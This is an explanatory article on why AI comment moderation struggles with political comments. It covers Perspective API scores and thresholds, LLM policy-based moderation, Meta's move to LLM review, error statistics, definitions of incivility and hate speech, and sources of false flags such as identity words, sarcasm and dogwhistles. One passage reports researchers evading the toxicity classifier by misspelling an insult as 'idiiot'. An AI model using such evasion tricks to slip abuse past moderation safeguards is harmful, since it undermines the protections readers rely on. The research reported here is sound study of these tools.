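# Why AI comment moderation struggles with political content

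## How software decides whether a comment stays up

Comment moderation is the practice of deciding whether to publish, hold for review, hide or remove the comments that people post on news sites, forums and social platforms. For a long time people did most of this work by hand, and many sites could not keep up. In 2016 the New York Times could open comments on only about 10 percent of its articles, according to Adams (2018), in *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations*. NPR, Reuters and Recode had closed their comment sections, Poynter (2017) reported. Software has since taken over part of the work. On some sites it sorts comments for a human moderator, and on others it publishes or rejects them without human review.

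Political comments are especially hard for this software to moderate because people argue about politics rudely but sincerely, and readers on opposite sides often disagree about which remark went too far. When a comment disappears, its author may conclude that the site removed it for its politics. Judging that complaint requires knowing how the software reached its decision. The process usually has several steps, some automatic and some settled in advance by whoever configured the software.

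### One comment, several outcomes

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs a moderation tool called Perspective API. An API lets one program send requests to another; here, a site sends a comment and gets a score back. One of the sample comments on Perspective's website in 2017 began "Climate change is happening and it's not changing in our favor" and went on to call anyone who thinks differently an idiot. Like many comments, it combined a political position with an insult. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) reports that it scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

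A site has to choose a threshold, meaning the score above which it acts, and the action to take. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for news comment software, rejects anything above 0.8 by default, so it would reject the climate comment. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for asking authors whether they really want to post and about 0.9 for alerting moderators. The climate comment falls below both, the first by only 0.01. In an example from Google's documentation, reproduced by the moderation-software project ModsysML, a platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest. A site that did this would publish the climate comment immediately. Sites can therefore treat the same comment with the same score differently, even if none of them has a rule about climate or the word "idiot". Perspective's model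 has changed since 2017, so the comment might score differently today.

Conversation AI, the research project that produced the Perspective tool, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

A milder option is to ask the commenter to rewrite. OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers, studied how people responded to such requests. Among those who edited their comments, 44.7 percent replaced or removed the offensive words and 7.6 percent rewrote the whole comment, according to AI Business' *Jigsaw says its AI-based comment moderation service now processes 500m requests*. These figures don't show how many people ignored the request. The climate commenter could delete the second sentence without losing the political point. Some commenters instead found wording that the model failed to detect. Researchers did this on purpose in the 2017 paper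 by spelling the insult "idiiot". Jigsaw later rebuilt the model to read text byte by byte instead of matching it against a fixed vocabulary, partly to cope with such misspellings.

Larger publishers have tended to combine software scores with human review. Editors at the New York Times used to read each comment as it came in. In June 2017 the paper began using Moderator, a tool built with Jigsaw, which charted comments by how likely editors were to approve them so that editors could handle similar ones together. Early on, the tool approved around 20 percent of comments automatically, according to Digital Trends; flagged comments went to a human. Google's documentation describes another arrangement for a publisher with a large team, in which moderators read every comment but spend the most time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain.

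If the site removes the comment, the author may be able to appeal. Appeals are one way a site learns of its false flags, which are comments it flagged although they broke no rule. It learns of only some of them this way, because many people don't appeal.

### A classifier learned from raters

Perspective is a classifier, a program that assigns a text a label or a score. To train it, Jigsaw gathered millions of comments from sources including Wikipedia and the New York Times, and paid raters to mark whether each one was toxic, meaning roughly rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Ten people rated each comment in the 2017 version; Google's later documentation gives three to ten. The label is the share of raters who said yes. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6, and the model learns to predict that share for comments it has never seen. *A New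 Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer version, by which time the training set had grown to 38 million human-labelled records drawn from the tool's own traffic, most of them in English.

A score of 0.9 is supposed to mean that more people would object to a comment than to one scored 0.7, not that the comment is worse. According to Google's documentation, 0.9 means that nine in ten people would find the comment toxic, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a mix unlike any real comment section, and the paper argues that the resulting scores match neither how severe a comment is nor how far raters agree about it. A site that wants to know what 0.84 means among its own readers therefore has to check a sample by hand.

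The model also scores each comment without the article above it or the comment it replies to. According to Google's documentation, a site could send this context in a field provided for it, but doing so would not change the score. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation left out. A long political comment that turned abusive only after that point could therefore pass.

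Despite all this, Perspective spread widely. It was free and fast, and it had the support of the New York Times, which had shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007 (Rieder and Skop, 2021, *The fabrics of machine moderation*). The newspaper used Perspective to triple the number of articles open to comments. In *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, Jigsaw reports more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day. Researchers came to depend on it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested the system itself, 50 used it to measure how people talk online, and most of the others used it to clean language models' training data or grade the models' output.

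That dependence was a problem because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers ran a well-known set of test prompts through a later version, 49 percent fewer counted as toxic than before. A newspaper that kept its threshold at 0.8 could have been moderating quite differently from one year to the next.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its stated reason, in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, is that AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool". Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Much of the published evidence on how software treats political comments rests on Perspective scores, and nobody will be able to rerun those measurements after it closes. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts, so the old results can still be inspected.

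### A language model reads the rules

Many sites replace the classifier with a large language model (LLM), the kind of general text model behind chatbots. An LLM can read a written policy and a comment, then judge whether the comment complies. When users of Discourse's Perspective add-on asked what to do after the closure, the replies pointed them to Discourse's LLM features.

Discourse's *Setting up toxicity detection in your community* shows how software can decide whether a comment stays up. The administrator writes instructions or copies the sample ones, which list ten grounds for calling a post toxic and ten for calling it positive. Each time someone posts, the software sends the instructions and the post to an AI model, which must answer with one word, "toxic" or "positive". A rule then searches the answer for the word "toxic". The other verdict is "positive" because "not toxic" would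 also trigger the rule. If the rule finds the word, the software takes the action the administrator chose from a menu, such as sending the post to a review queue, hiding it, deleting it, or silencing the author.

The climate comment probably breaks the sample policy's first rule, which covers insults aimed at individuals or groups. The policy also covers statements meant to provoke anger, a sarcastic or dismissive tone, and false information, so a forum that copied it unchanged would be asking the model to judge much of what people ordinarily write about politics.

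In this arrangement, written instructions take the place of a numerical threshold. The sample instructions include a rule to choose "positive" when unsure, which limits flags as a high threshold does for a classifier. An administrator who deletes that rule should expect more flags, but has no numerical setting from which to estimate how many more.

A site that uses a policy-reading model can change its rules by editing a paragraph, whereas a classifier would need new labels and new training. OpenAI has released models for this use, called gpt-oss-safeguard. At their release, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets could still do better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Hartmann and colleagues worry that whoever writes the instructions for a policy-reading model decides what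 counts as toxic, and that people keep track of changes to instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw kept track of its model.

### Counting the errors

Comparing these tools requires a few statistical terms. Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, 50 of which break its rules. The software flags 40 of those 50, along with 38 of the 950 acceptable comments.

- Recall is the share of rule-breaking comments that the software flags: 40 of 50, or 80 percent.
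- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that it flags: 38 of 950, or 4 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that do break a rule: 40 of 78, or 51 percent.

The last two figures describe the same 38 mistakes. A 4 percent false positive rate suggests a careful system, yet almost half of the comments it flags are acceptable. This happens when rule-breaking is rare, because a small share of the many acceptable comments can equal most of the few rule-breaking ones. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes, but the software then misses more comments that break the rules. If it now flags 25 of the rule-breaking comments and 5 of the acceptable ones, precision rises to 83 percent and recall drops to 50 percent.

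All three measures assume that somebody knows which comments really break the rules. In practice people supply the answers, and people differ. Kappa is a measure of how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Say two moderators read the same 100 comments. Both flag the same 5, each flags another 5 that the other lets through, and neither flags the remaining 85. They agree on 90 percent. But each of them flags only one comment in ten, so they would agree often even if they flagged at random: both would flag a given comment 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82 percent. Kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

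κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the kappa of 0.44 gives a fairer picture than the 90 percent agreement rate, because the moderators each flagged ten comments but had only five in common.

### Meta hands review to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is making the same move as the forums on a much larger scale. In May 2025 it wrote that LLMs were starting to outperform people in some policy areas, and that it was using them to clear posts from the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026, the company announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement wherever they consistently beat its current methods, and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). The early results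 it published were strong, but none concerned insults or political argument. The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had found before.

By June, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests at Meta, and the company was aiming for 90 percent or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times (cited in Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). Meta reports that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 percent more violations.

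Both percentages are relative, and Meta gave no starting point for either. If reviewers had been wrong in 10 of every 100 removals, 13 percent fewer errors would leave 8.7. If they had been catching 60 of every 100 violations, 10 percent more would make 66. The percentages are also averages, as Meta said in a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). A model could be far better than people at spotting scams and somewhat worse at political sarcasm, and still do better on average. Here too, the correct answers come from people. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. Where those reviewers would disagree with each other, what counts as an error depends partly on which of them Meta asked.

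Meta also publishes a figure for "enforcement precision" that is less reassuring than it looks. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. Precision usually means the share of removals that were correct, but Meta divides by everything posted. At 0.1 percent, Meta would wrongly remove 100 million of every 100 billion posts. That rate is consistent with precision of 90 percent if Meta removed a billion of those posts in all, or 50 percent if it removed 200 million.

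Some Meta employees think the shift to AI moderation is going too fast. The heise online article *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that they have complained about harmless posts being blocked and too few measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism, though in the autumn it blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on several political accounts. Staff also told the Guardian that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta responds that anyone can appeal. It has promised that people will keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, but its examples are reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts, and don't include appeals over a single deleted comment.

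## What toxic, uncivil and hateful mean in political talk

Whether a removal counts as a mistake depends on what the site meant to remove. People often use "toxic", "uncivil" and "hateful" as if they meant the same thing, but many political comments fit one of these words and not the others. Five invented comments show the differences:

- "This tax plan is crap, and so was the last one."
- "With respect, I think people on welfare should lose the right to vote."
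- "Our senator is a spineless idiot."
- "Abortion should be illegal in every state."
- "How brave of the governor to form an opinion, now that the polls are in."

The abortion comment comes closest to plain disagreement, which means contradicting what other people believe without insulting them or attacking their rights. Some readers would still say that it attacks their rights.

### Rude comments and intolerant comments

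Researchers had often treated civility as a matter of good manners. Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, separated the two. She defined politeness as etiquette, and civility as respect for democracy and for other people's place in it. Two coders read 268 messages from ten political newsgroups, an early kind of internet forum. They marked a message impolite if it contained things like name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or shouting in capitals. They marked it uncivil if it threatened democracy, threatened someone's rights or stereotyped a group. They found 22 percent of the messages impolite and 14 percent uncivil. About 8 percent were uncivil but polite, including a long manifesto for white supremacy that contained no rude words. People often apologised for being rude but never retracted uncivil remarks.

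Rossini (2022), in *Beyond Incivility*, kept the distinction but used different terms. She treats incivility as a matter of tone, some feature such as a swear word or an insult that the author could delete without changing what the comment says. Intolerance is in the substance of a comment that attacks people or denies them rights because of who they are or what they believe. One of her examples is the claim that people on welfare should not vote, which would be intolerant in any tone. The tax comment is only uncivil, since replacing "crap" with "bad" leaves its point intact. The senator comment is harder to classify, because "spineless" is an insult but may also be a complaint about how the senator votes.

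Rossini applied these definitions to 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, posted on news sites and Facebook. She classed 37.8 percent as uncivil and 7.8 percent as intolerant. Of the intolerant comments, 48 percent were civil in tone. A filter that removed every uncivil comment and no others would therefore have caught 52 percent of the intolerant ones, and about 11 percent of the comments it removed would have been intolerant.

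She also found that the odds of a comment giving reasons for its opinion were about 61 percent higher if it was uncivil, and 21 percent lower if it was intolerant. Rossini concludes that moderators should worry about substance more than tone. Her findings on reason-giving support part of that argument, but she didn't measure how either kind of comment affects readers. She also describes intolerance as thriving in like-minded discussions, although she found no significant link between intolerance and the absence of disagreement in her statistical model.

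A rule about substance also draws the moderator into the political argument. Papacharissi's coders had to decide whether a message threatened other people's rights, including their personal freedom. Someone who believes in a right to abortion could say that "Abortion should be illegal in every state" threatens that right, and someone who believes that a fetus has a right to life could say the same of "Abortion should be legal in every state". A moderator who looks only for swear words and insults can leave both comments up without taking a side.

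### Toxicity is a prediction about readers

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks, all of which a moderator could point to in the text. Perspective's main toxicity score differs from either definition because it also includes a comment's effect on the audience. A slide by Conversation AI describes the test as whether the comment's rudeness or unreasonableness is "likely to make you leave". The answer depends on who "you" are and what that person finds unreasonable. In politics, people often find the other side's position unreasonable however politely someone puts it.

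Suppose that half of all supporters of abortion rights would leave a discussion after reading the abortion comment, and that one in twenty opponents would. In a forum with 80 supporters and 20 opponents, 41 people would leave. In a forum with 20 supporters and 80 opponents, the same comment would make 14 people leave. A training label based on the share of raters who would leave would also change, from 0.41 with the first mix of raters to 0.14 with the second.

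Readers differ in how they judge and react to incivility. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that people who had experienced harassment, young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Rossini cites research by Emily Sydnor, who found that rude arguments entertain some people and put off those who dislike conflict. In *A Crisis of Civility?*, Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that different kinds of incivility had different effects on how much people in online political communities took part afterwards, so rating a comment as rude doesn't show whether it would make anyone leave.

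Measuring readers' reactions can still help a newspaper learn which comments drive them away. But if the newspaper uses that measure to decide what people may say, and one side's supporters are quicker to leave, or to say they would, it will block more of their opponents' opinions.

### Hate speech depends on a list of groups

Rossini treats hate speech as the type of intolerance that expresses hatred of a group. International law has no uniform definition of hate speech, according to *Twitter*, a response by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 to a rule that Twitter drafted in 2018. Each platform writes its own definition, usually by listing characteristics and banning attacks based on them.

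Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. It protects immigrants and refugees from the most severe attacks but allows criticism of immigration policy. YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, which applies to comments as well as videos, also lists veterans and the victims of major violent events. X, formerly Twitter, has a list much like Meta's. None of the three lists includes party or political belief.

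Whether Meta allows the welfare comment depends on its list of protected groups. Meta bans calls for "political exclusion", which it defines as denying people the right to take part in politics, but only when the target is a protected group. People on welfare are not one, so the comment stays up under this policy. Meta would have to remove the same comment about Muslims, but not about registered Republicans.

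The table below shows what each definition would tell a moderator to do, if the site banned whatever met that definition.

| Comment | Toxicity | Incivility (tone) | Intolerance (substance) | Meta's hateful conduct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax plan | Probably remove | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Welfare and voting | Depends on the readers | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Senator | Probably remove | Remove | Keep | Keep |
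| Abortion | Depends on the readers | Keep | Disputed | Keep |
| Governor | Depends on the readers | Disputed | Keep | Keep |

The governor comment is rated "disputed" under incivility because it contains no rude words. Papacharissi counted sarcasm as impolite. Rossini's coders looked for vulgarity, personal attacks, accusations of lying and attacks on arguments, so they would have had to decide whether praising the governor's bravery was a personal attack.

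Meta's hateful conduct policy would allow all five comments, but a platform might still remove them under other rules. YouTube has a separate harassment policy for attacks on individuals, and X has a rule against abuse and targeted harassment. Either might apply to someone who repeatedly insulted the senator.

Meta also changed its definition in January 2025, when it renamed and loosened its hate speech policy, according to Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025). Meta now allows users to call others mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate on these subjects as a reason. The previous version of the policy listed "mentally ill" among its banned insults, so removing such a comment was correct in 2024 but is now an error.

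### "All Republicans are..." and "All Democrats are..."

These lists omit political party, so posting "All Republicans are idiots" or "All Democrats are idiots" doesn't break Meta's hateful conduct policy. Posting "All evangelicals are idiots" does, because the policy bans insults about intelligence when they target a religious group. Many evangelicals in the United States are Republicans, so the comments about Republicans and evangelicals insult many of the same people. Meta, YouTube and X also ban threats of violence, whether or not the target belongs to a listed group.

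Other definitions would cover the comments about parties. Papacharissi counted even the label "liberal" as a mild stereotype if someone used it to place a person in a group. Rossini's definition of intolerance includes discrimination based on people's beliefs, which could cover party supporters. Discourse's sample policy prohibits insults aimed at groups but doesn't specify which groups. A small forum could therefore remove an American's comment that "All Democrats are idiots" while Facebook left it up, even if both sites applied their rules correctly.

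Twitter drafted a rule in 2018 that would have banned language treating members of a group as less than human. The groups it listed included people who share "political beliefs", as ARTICLE 19 recorded. Twitter then heard from 8,000 users in 30 countries. Respondents said that the list was too broad and that they should be free to use such language about political groups and hate groups, 9to5Mac reported. The rule Twitter announced in July 2019, in *Updating rules against hateful conduct*, covered only religion. By December 2021 Twitter had extended it to race, gender, disability and several other characteristics, but not to political beliefs.

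There is a good case for that decision, because parties seek power over other people and a rule against harsh language about them could shelter them from criticism. But Twitter's reason for the rule was that dehumanising language raises the risk of violence, and it's hard to see why this would stop being true when the target is a party. People choose their politics, but that isn't enough to justify the decision, since people can also change their religion and all these policies protect it.

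Two existing clauses could extend protection under hate speech rules to some political groups. Meta sometimes treats a word as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, depending on local circumstances. Where nearly all of a party's voters belong to one ethnic group, a moderator might reasonably read an attack on those voters as an attack on the ethnic group. Google's *Hate speech* policy for user-contributed material lists the usual characteristics and adds any other "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization". People argue in political comments about whether a party's supporters suffer systemic discrimination, and a moderator applying this clause would have to decide whether they do.

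### Toxicity scores and political news

If toxicity and incivility overlapped enough in practice, a site could use toxicity scores to find uncivil comments despite the difference in definition. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested this on television transcripts in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*. They used *Hannity* on Fox News, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC and *PBS NewsHour*, from the 17 days in February 2019 on which all three aired. One reader marked remarks in the 51 transcripts that seemed notably civil or uncivil. The team then selected 219 passages of about 200 words, most of them around those remarks and 48 at random. Two other people rated each passage on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. The researchers averaged the ratings, with 10 as the most uncivil, and compared them with Perspective's toxicity scores.

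| Programme | Human rating of passages (1 to 10) | Perspective score of passages (0 to 1) | Uncivil remarks per transcript, by human reader | Remarks per transcript that Perspective scored 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| MSNBC | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

Human raters and the Perspective software both rated Fox the least civil. People rated MSNBC less civil than PBS, but Perspective reversed that order. The correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.51 for passages and 0.29 for whole transcripts, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correlations between pairs of human raters were higher, from 0.65 to 0.86.

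Sarcasm explains part of the result. An MSNBC speaker said of the president, "I know he doesn't read", and suggested that someone read out parts of the Constitution. People rated that passage 7.75 out of 10 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.15. Hosts on Fox used more name-calling, such as "you psychos", which resembles the online insults Perspective was trained on. On PBS, some rude words came from guests or from reports of what others had said. A teacher whose school had suffered a shooting called the idea of arming teachers the "stupidest thing" she had ever heard. Hede and colleagues also traced some high scores to ordinary news vocabulary, including the names of religious and ethnic groups.

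These results are strong evidence against using average toxicity scores to rank news sources by civility, which some political scientists had begun to do. They are less relevant to comment sections, which Perspective was designed for. Of the passages that people considered civil or borderline, Perspective scored only one above 0.5. A site that acted only on high scores would therefore have wrongly flagged very little of this material, though it would have missed most of the sarcasm. The raters were all undergraduates at one university, and viewers with different politics might have rated Hannity and Maddow differently.

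Maiorova and Hadi P (2025) found similar problems when they ran Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, on about 337,000 comments under political TikTok videos. "Shameful. What an ugly display of cruelty" scored 0.8, while "If she were able to read she could have prepared better" scored 0.0005. The first comment condemns an action and the second mocks a person, so a moderator enforcing a rule against personal insults would want the second to score higher. These examples show the kinds of mistake the classifier makes, but Maiorova and Hadi P report no error rate. They also define toxicity more narrowly, requiring that the commenter intend to provoke. That would exclude comments from people who are merely angry, but a moderator can rarely tell intent from one comment.

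Another approach is to train software on tone and substance separately. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* (2024) used 13,000 American political tweets that people had labelled for impolite style and for intolerant substance. The task was difficult for the best classifiers of the time, because recognising political incivility often requires understanding the social context. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that result is now a weak guide to what software can do.

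It is a separate question whether the public wants moderators to remove uncivil comments or intolerant ones. In *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, Rossini and Vaccari (2025) designed an experiment in Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States that varies intolerance and incivility independently. Participants see discrimination, hateful speech or violent threats, in a civil or an uncivil tone, and the study examines how tone affects their support for moderation. The targets are women and LGBT people, so a further version with Republicans or Democrats as the target would be needed to show whether people want the same protection for a party's supporters.

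## Why software flags ordinary political opinions

Moderation software also flags comments that break no rule under any of these definitions. "Gay couples should be able to adopt" insults nobody and contains no rude word, but early toxicity classifiers tended to score sentences like it too high because of the word "gay". People who write about politics often run into this kind of error because they name groups and politicians, quote remarks that appal them, reply sarcastically, and discuss wars and killings in the news.

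### Names of groups and people

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in comments that raters called toxic. It can't tell from this whether a word is abusive or merely turns up near abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this problem in their toxicity model to its training data, which came from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. If one training comment in ten was toxic, a model that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would have been right three times in five. The same guess would usually be wrong on a news site where people are arguing about adoption law.

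The researchers fixed much of this by adding harmless Wikipedia text containing the affected words to the training set until the words were no longer a sign of toxicity there. The new model treated the different identity words more alike, with no loss of overall accuracy. Google also asked the public for such text through Project Respect, launched at the 2018 Sydney Gay and Lesbian Mardi Gras, which invited people to write a statement about themselves or someone they loved (Sillitoe, 2018, *Promoting pride and respect with artificial intelligence*). Google's *Fairness matters* explains that the text was needed because Perspective might mistake positive uses of "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" for negative ones.

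Extra data helps only with words that somebody thought to include, and people attach political insults to many others. Early users of Perspective argued about the sentence "Liberals are not stupid" on Product Hunt, a site for discussing new products. One user said the sentence might not appear toxic but was poorly framed and would make people defensive. He or she suggested opening with "Liberals want" instead. Another thought it dangerous for a program trained on Wikipedia and the New York Times to block people's thoughts. The first user may be right about persuasion, but few sites have a rule against poor framing. Anyone who denies an insult has to repeat it, and Perspective gave high scores to insults with "not" in front of them, according to the same 2017 paper that got "idiiot" past the software.

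The names of famous people can shift a toxicity score too. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) changed only the names in sentences. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. A site that rejected everything above 0.8 would have blocked the first comment and published the second. Politicians attract far more abuse than singers do, so a model could easily learn to associate a politician's name with toxicity. Comments naming that politician would then start closer to the threshold, whether they were critical or supportive.

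In May 2020, The Verge reported that YouTube was deleting comments within about 15 seconds if they contained either of two Chinese phrases. One means "communist bandit", an old insult for the Chinese Communist Party, and the other is a nickname for people paid to defend the Chinese government online. English translations and versions spelled in the Latin alphabet stayed up, which suggests that the filter was matching characters regardless of what the comment meant. YouTube called the deletions an error in its enforcement systems but didn't explain what caused it.

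Some people suspected that YouTube was deleting the comments to help the Chinese government. Supporters of the Communist Party may instead have reported so many comments containing the phrases that a model learned to associate them with abuse. The public evidence doesn't settle which of these happened, if either did. Platforms were relying more on automation that spring because of the pandemic, but users had been complaining about these deletions since 2019. Early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be highly transparent (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*). With a log of when and why the phrases entered the filter, people could have checked whether the suspicion about YouTube was correct.

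### Words about violence

Someone who writes about a war, a shooting or an execution needs the same verbs as someone making a threat. In New Zealand in 2020, Perspective gave a score above 0.9 to a tweet warning that a Russian COVID vaccine "will kill" people. Two of three reviewers judged the tweet not toxic. The writer was making a possibly false claim about medicine but wasn't threatening anybody. Hede and colleagues found that ordinary news vocabulary on American television also received high scores, which is a milder form of the same error.

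News events can also lead moderation software to flag a harmless word. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and police charged a man named Luigi Mangione. Some people online praised the killing, and Reddit has a rule against glorifying violence. By March 2025, according to The Verge, an automated Reddit moderation tool was flagging the word "Luigi" as potentially violent, even in comments about the Nintendo character. Many comments that broke the rule did use the name, but people also need it to discuss the trial, the health insurance industry or the death penalty.

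A static classifier doesn't learn the meanings that words acquire after it is trained. Bates and Gurevych (2023) point out in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* that topics and slurs change constantly and that retraining a system to keep up is expensive, partly because people have to label the new examples. A site under pressure to act quickly may instead add a word to a keyword filter, which can take effect within the hour but also flags every innocent use of the word.

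### Quotation, irony and the rest of the thread

In the invented comment "The councillor called migrants vermin, and nobody on the committee objected", the writer mentions a dehumanising word to condemn it. Philosophers distinguish mentioning a word from using it, and a human moderator would rarely confuse the two. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that language models often did. They studied counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge harmful or false claims. Such replies tend to repeat what they challenge, so models that missed the distinction labelled some of them as hate speech or misinformation. When moderation software makes this error, it removes comments that object to slurs as well as comments that use them.

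Replies may also make little sense alone. In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had people label comments from Wikipedia discussions, either alone or with the discussion's title and the comment being answered. In one experiment, context changed about 5 percent of the labels, making some comments look worse and others better. If only a few comments in a hundred break a rule, a change that size could affect which ones they are. The researchers also gave the context to the classifiers of the time and found no evidence that it improved them. Context could change more labels in political threads, because people arguing about an election probably depend more on shared political references than Wikipedia editors arguing over an article.

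How a comment should be labelled can depend heavily on the one before it, as in a Reddit thread from *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride march in Warsaw. One user asks why they are protesting in a country that isn't theirs. Another answers with a hypothetical: if you let me into your house and I saw you raping your sister, should I keep quiet because it's your house? A classifier that scored this reply alone would have only its text, which mentions a sex crime and addresses someone as "you". The annotators, who could see the whole thread, labelled it counterspeech, which the study defines as an argued reply offering another perspective.

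The first user's next comment, which the annotators labelled non-toxic, is sarcastic: "Ah yes, stopping what is universally recognized as a crime is imperialism." Read literally, it states the view that the user is mocking. Political sarcasm often exaggerates an opponent's position in this way. Someone who writes "Great plan, let's deport everyone who can't spell" may be attacking a deportation policy, but software that took the sentence literally would interpret it as a call for mass deportation.

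People struggle with irony too. When the annotators in the study agreed that a comment had a toxic implication, their agreement on whether it was sarcastic averaged a kappa of only 0.19 across six languages. Part of this low agreement is an artefact, because each annotator chose which implication to describe and two people may have had different ones in mind. According to Young's *Dogwhistles, Discrimination, Humour and the Law*, courts and platform moderators also sometimes struggle to identify discrimination in satire and irony.

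Without context, software also passes comments that their targets would find insulting. Critics of Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, call her "Climate Barbie". Perspective gave the phrase a toxicity score of 0.06. Of 471 tweets containing it during the 2019 Canadian election, the software flagged 24. A site that lowered its threshold far enough to catch the rest would also flag many harmless comments about the climate.

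### Tools that look for hidden meaning

All these errors come from missing part of what a comment means. Some newer tools use language models to look for dogwhistles, which are phrases that sound ordinary to most people but carry a second message to some. These tools risk flagging a comment for a message its writer didn't intend.

There are good reasons to want such a tool. Saul and Drainville argue in *Politics and the evolution of the dogwhistle* that political actors use dogwhistles to rally support for movements people would otherwise reject, and that the phrases evolve along with the platforms. A fixed list of banned words will therefore always miss newer phrases. In October 2026 CyberWell, an organisation that advises Meta on antisemitism, urged technology companies to build contextual, linguistic and subject-matter expertise into AI moderation so that it could recognise antisemitic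 messages.

Respectify sells this kind of detection to ordinary websites. David Millington and Nick Hodges launched it in February 2026 as a tool to teach people to argue better, unlike tools that delete comments and ban users. It analyses each comment before publication and, if it finds a problem, gives the commenter feedback and a chance to edit. Site owners choose what it looks for, with options that include off-topic comments, objectionable material and dogwhistles. On its plugin page, Respectify recommends the tool for news sites covering sensitive topics and for "political discussion where coded language is common", and says the feedback is "not meant for censorship".

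Showing commenters a reason is better than silently deleting their comments, but it works best when the text contains something to fix. In OpenWeb's study of rewrite requests, the most common edit was to replace or remove an offensive word. A sentence flagged as a dogwhistle has no offensive word to remove. The feedback amounts to an accusation about motive, and the commenter can only drop the point or reword it, which the software may flag again.

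The sentence "Our town should look after its own people first" can be a coded attack on immigrants or an objection to the council funding a stadium in the next county. If 1,000 people post it on local news sites, 50 with the first meaning and 950 with the second, software that sees only the text must either flag all 1,000 comments and be wrong about 950, or flag none and miss all 50. A more capable model could estimate more accurately that one writer in twenty means harm, but it couldn't identify which ones, because the text is the same in every case.

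Judging whether the sentence is hostile requires context from outside it. A hostile reading is more likely if the article is about a hostel for asylum seekers, and much less likely if it is about a stadium. Respectify uses the article, but its changelog records a bug, fixed in version 0.2.7, that arose partly because the dogwhistle check could run without the article's text. The resulting error could block comments altogether. Commenters whose comments were blocked may well have thought that somebody objected to their opinions.

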